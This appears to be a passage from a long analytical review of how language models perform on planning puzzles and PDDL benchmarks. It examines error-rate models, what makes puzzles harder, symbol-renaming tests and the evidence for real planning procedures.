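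The fitted values put the 50% point at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares the fitted curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a constant error rate that has the same 50% point.

| Moves requested | Threshold formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 98% | 71% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 260 | 10% | 25% |
| 520 | 1% | 6% |

The threshold formula gives near-perfect accuracy followed by a steep fall, without any change of method. A curve too steep for a constant error rate therefore does not prove that the model has switched methods.

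The evidence for the formula comes from about 200,000 prompts, covering three models and eight tasks, including list reversal, arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi. The formula failed completely in only one case, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where accuracy went up and down erratically as the numbers got longer. When the prompt made the model add digit by digit with a fixed procedure, the formula fitted. The model had probably been using different methods for different lengths, which is a real change in behaviour.

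A further experiment tested the proposed cause by changing the prompt. If irrelevant tokens are the problem, labelling each digit with its place should help the model attend to the right digit. Instructions to multiply numbers as polynomials attach such a label to every digit. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro was with the ordinary prompt.

The fit is weaker evidence about the cause. Assuming that errors grow as √c fits the data equally well on average. In the tasks where the formula works, q ranges from about 0.6 to 14, and 0.6 is hard to interpret as a number of directions. The experiments also score whole answers, so they don't show where the first error occurred.

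### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model only has to execute, because it is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary).

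The first experiment tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without a reasoning trace. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. The team counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake didn't count against later turns.

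The rise could have come from the conversation getting longer or from the model's own mistakes building up in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone had an effect. The models also did worse the more errors the history contained, which the team calls self-conditioning. Very large models without reasoning traces, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but less accurate after a faulty one.

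Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their training, or because their old traces weren't kept in the conversation. The team found that the models' new traces didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also reduced the effect in the models without reasoning traces.

Self-conditioning is a weaker explanation for the puzzle results than it first appears. A move list fails at its first error, and a model's own wrong moves can't cause that error because every earlier move in the list is correct. Mistakes in the trace, where a model may write several faulty drafts before its final answer, could still contribute, but this experiment didn't test that. Length could explain the first error, because it can raise the chance of an error on the next move even when every previous move is right.

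Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These results are from September 2025. The team points out that a sum can be split up and done in parallel, so a long sum may be easier than an equally long chain of puzzle moves.

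### Choosing a move and updating the position

A model can make an error in a puzzle by choosing the wrong move, or by choosing the right one and then losing track of where the pieces are. The Apple answer format lists only moves, so the second kind of error stays hidden until it leads to a bad move later. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied the solution strategy and also asked for the position after every move, which makes both kinds of error visible.

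They also ran each step as a separate request containing only the current position, so the error rate for a step no longer depended on how much the model had already written. They repeated each step 25 times for the Tower of Hanoi and 50 times for Checker Jumping.

When OpenAI's o4-mini made an error in the Tower of Hanoi, it had usually chosen the wrong move, whereas in Checker Jumping it had usually chosen the right move but written down the wrong position. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, the model often left one out, which made the board too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker instead. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that Hanoi positions are easier to copy because every disk has its own number, whereas checkers of one colour all look alike, but they didn't test this by numbering the checkers.

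The errors were also distributed differently in the two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks, and no steps stood out. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps, but it got a few wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern with 15 of each colour. The error-prone steps mostly differed between models, so they aren't simply the hardest moves in the puzzle.

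The usual remedy for random errors is to ask several times and take the most common answer. If a model is wrong 8% of the time, taking the majority of three independent answers lowers the error rate to less than 2%. If it is wrong 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake, voting raises the error rate to 65%. With voting on each step, o4-mini solved 76% of Checker Jumping puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour but only 16% of those with 12. A few bad steps caused that fall, rather than a general decline in accuracy.

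The difficulty of a step also depends on where the model starts. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and in every sample when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé used this to build a method, also called LEAD, that compares predictions from several starting points. The method raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers of each colour to 76%.

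The finding also means that error rates for steps requested separately may not match those in one long answer, because removing the history takes away some of a model's mistakes but also some of the context that helps it. The division of errors into wrong moves and wrong positions covers only o4-mini.

### Claims of a real limit

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that models that generate answers one token at a time have a built-in limit on tracking a changing state. In their main test, a model must rearrange up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across 12 models, the pass rate fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

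One proposed explanation is that the error rate rises steadily with each step. For GPT-4o, the fitted rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, which fits the data better than a constant rate. GPT-4o solved 78% of problems at depth 10. With a constant error rate, it would have solved 47% at depth 30, but it solved 34%. A statistical test on 5,000 problems also rejected the constant rate.

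That is good evidence against the pᵀ model, but it doesn't establish that errors become more likely later in a solution. Guo and colleagues fitted the error rates to the overall curve of accuracy against depth, and they acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how often a model fails after a correct start. Deeper problems are harder to search because the model has to find the swaps itself, and this greater difficulty from the first step onwards could produce the same curve. The paper defines a measure of the first step with a wrong state, and hazard rates based on it would distinguish the two explanations.

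The case for an architectural limit is weaker still. The paper estimates that attention can carry far more information than the task needs, so that limit doesn't explain the failures. The paper suggests instead that attention spreads out more as the trace grows, but by its own calculation, the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. Training a model on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length gained less than one percentage point, which the paper interprets as a sign of a ceiling. This was a single model with 8 billion parameters, and the paper says that larger models and datasets are needed.

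The number of steps a model can complete depends heavily on the task, so the range of 19 to 31 is not a general limit either. GPT-5 kept a running total, which also requires exact state tracking, for 2,176 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro could follow the supplied Hanoi rule for about 130 moves before its accuracy fell to 50%. Both tasks give the model a procedure, whereas the swapping puzzle requires it to find one.

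Utsho and colleagues make a broader claim, based on nine puzzles, that the models they tested rely on brittle heuristics. They define "reasoning collapse" as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, and expect accuracy to decline gradually with real algorithmic reasoning and abruptly with pattern matching. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on difficulty levels from 1 to 5 or higher, and the average pass rate fell most sharply between levels 3 and 4.

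The definition can't support that conclusion, because any curve that goes from high to low has a steepest point. In the table for p = 0.99 above, the steepest point lies between six and seven disks, although nothing about the model changes there. Utsho and colleagues give the same pᵀ formula in their description of the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a "sharp collapse". By their own reasoning, then, a correct algorithm with occasional slips would also produce an abrupt fall. Their difficulty levels are another problem, because the distance between levels 3 and 4 is a design choice that differs from puzzle to puzzle.

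Their failure records are more useful than the shape of the curve because they separate answers that break a rule from those that are incomplete or unreadable. The models differ considerably, with incomplete or unreadable answers making up nearly half of all results for Kimi K2 but almost none for GPT-5 Pro. Guo and colleagues also sorted their failed traces and found that 21% had ended too early, 35% had mixed up the state and 27% had applied an operation wrongly.

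### Different causes with the same pass rate

A pass-rate curve can rule out a specific formula, as the poor fit of the constant error rate shows, but it can't show why a model fails, because very different behaviour can produce the same pass rate. For example, each hypothetical model below solves the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi 8% of the time.

| Behaviour over 255 moves | Hazard rate | Attempts with no error in the first 31 moves |
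|---|---|---|
| Slips at random on 1% of moves | Flat | 73% |
| Becomes less reliable as the answer grows | Rises steadily from near zero to 2% | 96% |
| Fails 47% of the time on each of four hard moves and never elsewhere | Zero except for four spikes | Depends on where the hard moves are |
| Uses a wrong method on 92% of attempts and goes wrong at once | Very high at the start, then zero | 8% |
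| Stops early on 92% of attempts without breaking a rule | Zero | All that have not yet stopped |

Testing more puzzle sizes doesn't solve the problem, because the share of attempts that use a wrong method, or the number of hard moves, can change with size in whatever way fits the accuracy curve.

Only the wrong method and the early stop could count as a sudden breakdown, and only if they become common once the puzzle passes a certain size. In the first three rows, the model may be doing the same thing in a large puzzle as in a small one, but with more chances to fail. The simulator's records are enough to tell most of these cases apart. To tell whether the model chose a bad move or lost track of the position, the model also has to write out the position after each move.

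## What makes a puzzle harder for a model?

Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of the solution. It also gives the model one more object to track, a longer answer to write, and a puzzle it has probably seen less often in training. Any of these changes could lower the pass rate. Most puzzle studies plot accuracy against a single number, such as the number of disks or pairs, but raising that number by one changes different things in different puzzles.

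### What changes as a puzzle grows

Longer solutions are harder because each move is another chance to make a mistake. More legal moves in a position give the model more options to compare, and when valid solutions are scarce, even a legal move can make the attempt fail. The model also has to keep track of the current position and fit its answer within the token limit. If the puzzle appeared in its training data, the model may be able to recall a method instead of finding one.

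In the table, n is the number of disks, checkers of each colour, pairs or blocks. The Blocks World column assumes three stacks, and the River Crossing positions include which side the boat is on.

| | Tower of Hanoi | Checker Jumping | River Crossing | Blocks World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in the shortest solution | 2ⁿ − 1 | (n + 1)² − 1 | Roughly proportional to n for a given boat | Roughly proportional to n |
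| Legal moves in a position | 2 or 3 at any size | At most 2 at any size | Grows with n and with the boat | At most 6 at any size |
| Scarcity of valid solutions | Low, because a solver can undo any move | High, because many legal moves lead to dead ends | Depends on the boat | Low, because a solver can undo any move |
| Possible positions | 3ⁿ | (2n + 1)!/(n! × n!) | 6 × 2ⁿ − 4 | n! × (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 |
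| Length of the written answer | Roughly doubles with each disk | Grows roughly with n² | Roughly proportional to n | Roughly proportional to n |
| Likely familiarity from training | High | Lower | High for three pairs, lower for more | High for small versions |

The last row is a guess, because none of these studies measured how often a puzzle appears in training data. Utsho and colleagues give the number of positions for the first two puzzles. Mannem and colleagues derive most of the solution lengths and move counts. They report up to three legal moves per position in Checker Jumping, but the rules allow only two, because at most one checker on each side of the empty cell can slide or jump into it.

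A puzzle with few legal moves can still be hard. In the checker puzzle with two checkers of each colour, a model can get stuck after two legal moves by sliding one red checker into the empty cell and then sliding the other red one up behind it. If the model then tries a third move, the simulator reports an illegal move at position 3, although the mistake was at position 2. In the Tower of Hanoi, a legal but mistaken move only adds extra moves to the solution.

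River Crossing has far more options. With five pairs and a boat for three, a solver can load the boat in 175 ways at the start, and only 30 of them are safe. Checking a move also takes more work. In Blocks World, a solver only has to check the tops of two stacks, while in River Crossing it has to check who is with whom on both banks and in the boat.

The number of positions in a puzzle is a poor guide to whether a model will fail it, as Shojaee and colleagues found for the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has only 44 safe positions, but could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 243.

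### A hundred pairs can be easier than five

In River Crossing, a larger puzzle is not always harder for a model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, with 2 to 100 pairs and a boat for two, three or four people, and ran each version ten times. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most, and used the most tokens, with four and five pairs and a boat for three, although those puzzles can be solved in 9 and 11 crossings.

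The 100-pair puzzle is long but needs almost no search. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back and picks up the next pair. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so nobody is in danger. This routine takes 197 crossings. The same model failed consistently at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, so the modest difference in length is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure.

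A boat for three doesn't allow this routine, because it holds only one complete pair. In general, n pairs can cross in a boat for k people if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1, so at most three pairs can cross in a boat for two.

The reason follows from a classification in *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018), which covers an older puzzle about jealous husbands and their wives that has the same rules. An actor can't be on a bank with other agents unless their own agent is there too. So either all the agents are on one bank, or agents are on both banks and every actor is with their own agent.

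If the boat holds three, at most five pairs can get across the river. The first agents to land on the far bank must form complete pairs with the actors there, and three seats allow at most three such pairs. Someone must then bring the boat back. If all the agents return, they undo their crossing, so one complete pair has to return, which leaves two pairs on the far bank. Ferrying one pair at a time makes no progress, because a pair has to return each time. The agents still on the near bank must therefore all leave together, and the boat has room for only three of them in addition to the two already across.

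With five pairs, a solver has no choice in how many agents cross. Exactly three have to join three actors on the far bank, and after one pair returns, the last three agents have to fill the boat. With four pairs, a solver has a little more choice.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this scarcity of valid solutions. That is plausible, but they didn't count the solutions, and scarcity doesn't easily explain why Gemini had little trouble with the classic version, which has three pairs and a boat for two. That version is also at its solvable limit and also takes 11 crossings, and the closely related puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals has only four shortest solutions, according to *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (2022).

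The five-pair puzzle has ten people to track instead of six and 30 safe first moves instead of nine. It is probably also less familiar, since the three-couple puzzle goes back to a collection from about the year 800. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matters. To test familiarity, one could disguise the three-pair puzzle with an unfamiliar story and see whether Gemini still solves it.

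### Finding a plan and finding the shortest plan

Difficulty also depends on what the grader accepts. The usual version of Blocks World is easy if the grader accepts any valid plan, because the table has room for every block. A solver can move every misplaced block to the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. The resulting plan is at most twice as long as necessary, since every misplaced block has to move at least once and this method moves none of them more than twice.

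Finding the shortest plan for rearranging stacks of blocks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large instance. The hard part is choosing which blocks to put on the table temporarily when several stacks are in each other's way. A model could know a good method for finding a valid plan and still fail to find the shortest one.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) scored the validity and length of plans separately. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocks World problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard formal notation for planning problems. A program checked whether each plan was valid, and the team compared the plan's length with that of the shortest possible plan. The counts below come from the paper's appendix.

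| Test | What grows | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of the towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Grand Challenge | Height, number of towers and number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest tests, which doesn't match these counts.

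The longest valid plan had 619 actions, so Gemini 3 Pro could plan much further ahead than the models in the 2025 puzzle studies. But the results say less about finding shortest plans than the first and third rows suggest. The team built the first three tests so that a simple formula gives the shortest length:

shortest length = 2 × (blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

In the smallest Grand Challenge problem, the goal is to put one block on another. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so clearing them takes 20 actions and the final stacking takes 2. The obvious plan, clearing both blocks and then stacking them, is also the shortest. A model that follows it without wasting actions receives the full optimality score, even if it never compares it with other plans.

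In Interleaved Harvest, the obvious routine no longer gives the shortest plan. By the team's formula, the shortest plan moves one block from each tower directly onto the new stack instead of putting it on the table first. Gemini produced valid plans about as often as in the ordinary Harvest test, but most of them were about 25 to 35% longer than necessary. The prompt printed in the paper asks for a correct plan and doesn't mention the shortest one, so the extra actions don't show that the model ignored an instruction.

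Bohnet and colleagues also ran LAMA, a conventional planning program, with a 60-second limit. It failed on interleaved problems with more than 20 towers, while Gemini solved eight of them. On smaller problems, the ranking varied. With ten towers, LAMA found the shortest plan, which took 106 actions, and Gemini needed 132. With twelve, Gemini needed 182 actions and LAMA needed 260, though 152 would have been enough. A planner with more time might have done better on the large problems, so the comparison doesn't show that conventional search can't solve them.

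### Long plans that need no search

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses a version reduced to a straight corridor, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep walking towards the goal, so a longer corridor makes the plan longer without giving the model any real choices to make.

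The benchmark has 80 maps, covering 20 corridor lengths from 5 to 100 with four rotations of each. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B tried each map eight times, with at most 32,768 tokens per attempt. Accuracy fell consistently once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and correct answers became much rarer in corridors longer than 50. The number of moves alone can't explain this drop, because DeepSeek-R1 had sometimes solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, a much longer puzzle that also requires choices.

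Monti and colleagues also report *prefix accuracy*, a partial-credit score equal to the share of required moves that the answer has in the correct position. An answer longer than the solution scores zero. If the solution has four moves, an answer with only the first three correct scores 75%, while a five-move answer scores zero. Despite its name, the measure counts correct moves even after the first mistake, so it differs from the first-failure position.

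In a corridor, every correct move is the same letter, so prefix accuracy mostly measures how close the model gets to the right number of letters without going over. For a 50-move solution, an answer that is one move short scores 98%, while an answer that is one move too long scores zero. The average score therefore depends heavily on whether a model tends to undercount or overcount, even when the errors are the same size.

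Counting appears to be the main problem in the experiments, as Monti and colleagues acknowledge, although their abstract suggests a fundamental constraint on planning ahead. In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and a conventional planner then worked out the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly, even though the model no longer had to plan. Only seven of the 320 runs had syntax errors. In many of the other failed runs, the model described a corridor of the wrong length, and the planner solved that corridor correctly.

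The model also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, although the plans are equally long. In the text version of a vertical map, each cell is on its own line, which may make the cells harder to count. Stating the corridor's length in the prompt would be a useful control. If accuracy then stayed high in long corridors, the failures would be due to misreading the map rather than to planning or writing a long answer.

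SokoBench is also a counterexample to the drop in reasoning effort that Shojaee and colleagues observed. The models' reasoning traces kept getting longer as the corridor puzzles grew. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same action or thought until they reached the token limit.

### Training on the shortest solutions

Mannem and colleagues built a benchmark, RecurrReason, that includes a shortest solution for every puzzle, so models did not have to search for solutions during training. They trained the models to predict each next position. Because they used small, older models, T5-small with 60 million parameters and GPT-2 with 124 million, the results show which puzzles are easy to learn from examples, not what a modern reasoning model can do.

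After training on sizes one to seven, the best model solved 81% of Blocks World puzzles at sizes eight to ten. No model solved a River Crossing puzzle of any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the best model solved only a one-disk puzzle. But the benchmark has just 42 Hanoi puzzles at sizes one to seven, compared with 549 for Blocks World, so the Hanoi result may reflect a lack of examples.

The larger Blocks World puzzles didn't need longer solutions, either. The shortest solutions averaged 9.1 moves with seven blocks and 8.4 with ten. The team kept only puzzles that its search program could solve within a limit, which may have removed the harder large ones. The model's success at ten blocks shows it could handle more blocks, but not that it could carry out longer plans.

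### Measuring difficulty from the problem itself

A researcher can measure a puzzle's difficulty by the length of its shortest plan instead of the number of disks or blocks. Breadth-first search finds the shortest plan by trying all plans with one action, then all plans with two, and so on. This search is exact but soon becomes too slow, so planning researchers also use quick estimates called heuristics.

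One of these, h_add, ignores the harm that actions do. In PDDL, an action needs certain facts to be true, makes some new facts true and makes others false. The heuristic leaves out the last part, so a fact that has become true stays true. It then gives each fact a cost:

- A fact that is true at the start costs 0.
- Any other fact costs 1 plus the total cost of everything needed for the action that produces it, using the cheapest such action.

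The value of h_add is the sum of the costs of all the goal facts.

Suppose block A is on block B, block C is on the table, and the goal is to put B on C. Lifting A makes B clear, so h_add counts one action for "B is clear". Picking up B brings the count to 2, and placing it on C brings it to 3, so h_add is 3. The real plan takes four actions, because the hand has to put A down before it can pick up B. The heuristic misses that step because it ignores that lifting A fills the hand. It can also overestimate, because it counts a step twice when two goals share it.

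*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested how well such estimates rank problems by the length of their shortest plan. The measure was rank correlation, where 1 means that two orderings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. Averaged over three sets of planning problems, h_add scored 0.931 and the number of unmet goals 0.802. The number of objects, which is the closest equivalent of n in the puzzle studies, scored considerably lower, at 0.657. The paper's own retrieval model, trained for this task, scored only 0.400.

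The problems were small, with shortest plans of at most 12 actions. The team left out any that breadth-first search couldn't solve within its limits, so the hardest problems are missing, and the correlation may be lower for them.

A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that the estimate is close to the true length. In a common PDDL encoding of the Tower of Hanoi, h_add equals the number of disks, so it gives 8 for the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves. It still orders the puzzles perfectly, because more disks always mean a longer solution, but it doesn't reflect the exponential growth in solution length. It would be a poor way to compare the Tower of Hanoi with River Crossing.

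Even a perfect estimate of plan length would measure only structural difficulty, which is a property of the problem, not the model. Debnath and colleagues found that renaming the symbols in a problem lowered a model's success rate, although the shortest plans stayed the same. They also tested Qwen 2.5-72B on Logistics, a set of package-delivery problems. h_add ranked these problems almost exactly in the right order (correlation 0.976), but the model solved almost none of them, whether the plans were short or long.

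## What does a high pass rate on new planning problems show?

A correct plan may come from memory or from hints in a problem's wording. Planning researchers worried about this long before language models could plan. For the 1998 planning competition, Drew McDermott disguised a delivery problem by giving its actions and facts unrelated names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that he wanted to check that the competing programs could handle any domain, not just familiar ones. Researchers now test language models with the same technique, called obfuscation.

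*PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark of planning problems, includes Mystery Blocks World, which keeps the rules and goals of Blocks World but changes the names. A deceptive version uses real words with the wrong meaning, so "pick up" might become "attack", and a randomised version uses meaningless strings. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocks World problems, one of the deceptive ones and none of the randomised ones. *PlanBench* reports slightly higher scores on the disguised versions, with 26 of 600 deceptive problems and 12 of 600 randomised ones solved. It attributes GPT-4's success on the ordinary problems to pattern matching, since reasoning shouldn't depend on names.

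OpenAI's o1-preview did far better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the deceptive ones and 37.3% of a randomised set (*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, 2024). The problems had only three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 Mystery problems in about a quarter of a second each.

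### 360 new tasks in eight domains

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test. They first posted the paper in November 2025 and added newer models in 2026. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, each a set of rules from which a program can generate any number of tasks. One is Blocks World. In the others, the solver makes sandwiches for children with allergies, runs a lift, coordinates planetary rovers, paints floor tiles, pushes boxes, delivers packages, or collects spanners to tighten nuts.

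The team generated 45 new tasks per domain, similar in size to those in the competition. The Blocks World tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks. Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL, a standard plan validator, replayed every plan, and any valid plan counted as correct, regardless of length. For the disguised version, the team replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string.

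| System | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, another classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

The planners' scores stay the same because their search doesn't depend on names. With one attempt per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to rank it above the best planner, and its loss of 14 tasks after renaming could also be chance. GPT-5's loss of 53 is too large to be chance. The comparison also doesn't adjust for computing power. LAMA ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit, and Corrêa and colleagues note that the language models need vastly more computation. Still, a language model without tools matched specialised search programs, only three years after GPT-4 had solved almost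 no renamed tasks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 68% applies to this set of tasks and doesn't measure its general ability, because the score can change with how the tasks are made larger. In *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini's score fell to nearly 0% on larger package-delivery tasks from one generator but stayed above 75% on larger tasks from another, although the rules were the same.

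The models wrote several valid plans with more than 500 actions. Bohnet and colleagues cite the study for Blocks World solutions with up to 477 blocks and plans of up to 1,194 steps, but 477 is the number of blocks in the largest task, and 1,194 is the length of the longest plan that LAMA found.

### Stable totals can hide large changes

The results by domain make Gemini 2.5 Pro look less robust to renaming than its net loss of nine tasks suggests. It lost 32 tasks in four domains and gained 23 in the other four. In Blocks World, it solved 21 tasks with ordinary names and 28 with random strings. In the lift domain, it fell from 23 to 9. Random strings probably don't make Blocks World easier, so that gain may be chance, but the drop in the lift domain is hard to explain that way. The model also used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks it solved, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

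Bohnet and colleagues went beyond renaming and rewrote Blocks World as an abstract graph problem. The table became a root node, each stack became a branch, and moving a block became detaching a node and attaching it elsewhere. In three of their tests, with 124 problems in total, Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for 43 in the blocks version and 41 in the graph version.

The totals nearly match, but the model often solved different problems. Of the 33 Grand Challenge problems, it solved eight in both versions, eight only as blocks and six only as graphs. It solved the graph version of half the problems it had solved as blocks, and of about a third of those it had failed as blocks. The model can clearly plan without the vocabulary of blocks, but its success on one version only weakly predicts success on the other. Repeated attempts at the same version would show how much of the mismatch is ordinary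 variation between runs.

### What renaming removes and what it leaves

The disguised Blocks World used by Debnath and colleagues shows how obfuscation works. An action called act1 applies to an object x if pred1(x), pred3(x) and pred5 are true. It makes pred2(x) true and those three false. Anyone who knows Blocks World can decode this. Because pred5 involves no object, it probably means that the hand is empty, and act1 is "pick up".

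Renaming removes everyday associations, such as the expectation that someone who picks up a block is then holding it, and prevents a model from copying a stored plan word for word. But the pattern of conditions and effects remains, and a model that has seen a domain often enough may recognise it and recall a method for solving it. A prompt can also identify the original domain directly. The one that Debnath and colleagues printed still had the comment "Blocks planning domain" above the renamed rules.

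Corrêa and colleagues checked whether Gemini named the hidden domain in its traces, and found that it did so for four of the eight domains. If recognition explained Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, the disguise should have hurt it more in the other four. But the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is the study's best evidence that the model can plan from the formal rules alone, but it isn't conclusive, because a model may recognise a domain without naming it.

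A fall in the pass rate after renaming is also ambiguous. Random strings may take more tokens to write and may be easier to miscopy, so a model could fail even if its planning is sound.

### Renaming a few symbols at a time

Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocks World problems and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens.

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
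|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer, so the decline came from invalid plans. Only the names changed, so the experiment separates the difficulty of reading a problem from the difficulty of solving it, which comparing two different domains can't do.

The only model tested in this way was Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without the reasoning training of o1 or DeepSeek-R1, and it could write at most 2,048 tokens. That was plenty for the answers, since the shortest plans had no more than ten actions, but it left much less room for working out what the new names meant, which is what Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have used its extra tokens for. A reasoning model with a higher token limit might lose far less. The grader also rejected any action that used an original name, so a model that planned correctly but wrote "stack"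 instead of the new name would have failed.

The drop from 67.5% to 40.0% means 27 valid plans fell to 16 out of 40, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap slightly. In a separate test by the same team, the model solved 30% of ordinary Blocks World problems and 35% of fully disguised ones. Those were different sets of problems, so the result doesn't refute the paired experiment, but it suggests that the exact size of the drop isn't reliable.

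### Some names are worse than others

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail at planning. It earned a reward whenever the target model's plan missed the goal, and a conventional solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. On Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of the problems with the original names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the invented names. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 92% with the original names to 44% with random words, and only slightly further, to 40%, with the invented names.

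A model that solves problems under one disguise may therefore fail under another. The random strings that Corrêa and colleagues used may be a fairly mild disguise. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) compared disguises for the rules of 35 games and found that dictionary words lowered the models' performance most and random strings least. In contrast, o1-preview scored lower on random strings than on deceptive words, but the deceptive words had been public since 2022, so it may have seen them in training.

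Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each invented name stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, and it planned well when the team rewrote the problems using the model's translations. The effect was clearest on a simple navigation task and somewhat weaker on Blocks World. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* had predicted in 2024 that supplying a translation would close much of the gap for a model that could combine reasoning steps. DeepSeek-R1 could decode the names and plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once, so its low pass rate on the disguised problems doesn't mean that it lacks a planning procedure.

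### A working procedure, but which one?

Success on newly generated tasks is strong evidence that the models aren't recalling the answers. Guessing can't explain long plans either. If errors are independent, a model that gets about one in 700 actions wrong has only an even chance of getting 500 in a row right. The models must have some procedure that works on new instances, and every valid plan shows directly that the answer follows the rules.

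A model may solve new planning problems with a much simpler procedure than they appear to require. GPT-5 solved all 45 spanner tasks, while LAMA solved 15. In this domain, each spanner works once and the agent can't walk back, so a solver only needs to pick up every spanner on the way. LAMA is guided partly by estimates that, like h_add, ignore what an action uses up, so they treat one spanner as enough for all the nuts. GPT-5 may have done better by finding the simple routine, without any search.

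Bohnet and colleagues tried to infer the model's procedure from how much it reasoned. When Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem. They take this as evidence that the model simulates the plan step by step. Simulation would produce a constant number of tokens per step, but so would writing out a routine plan several times. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model was repeating a pattern, and the interface they used shows only summaries of the reasoning trace.

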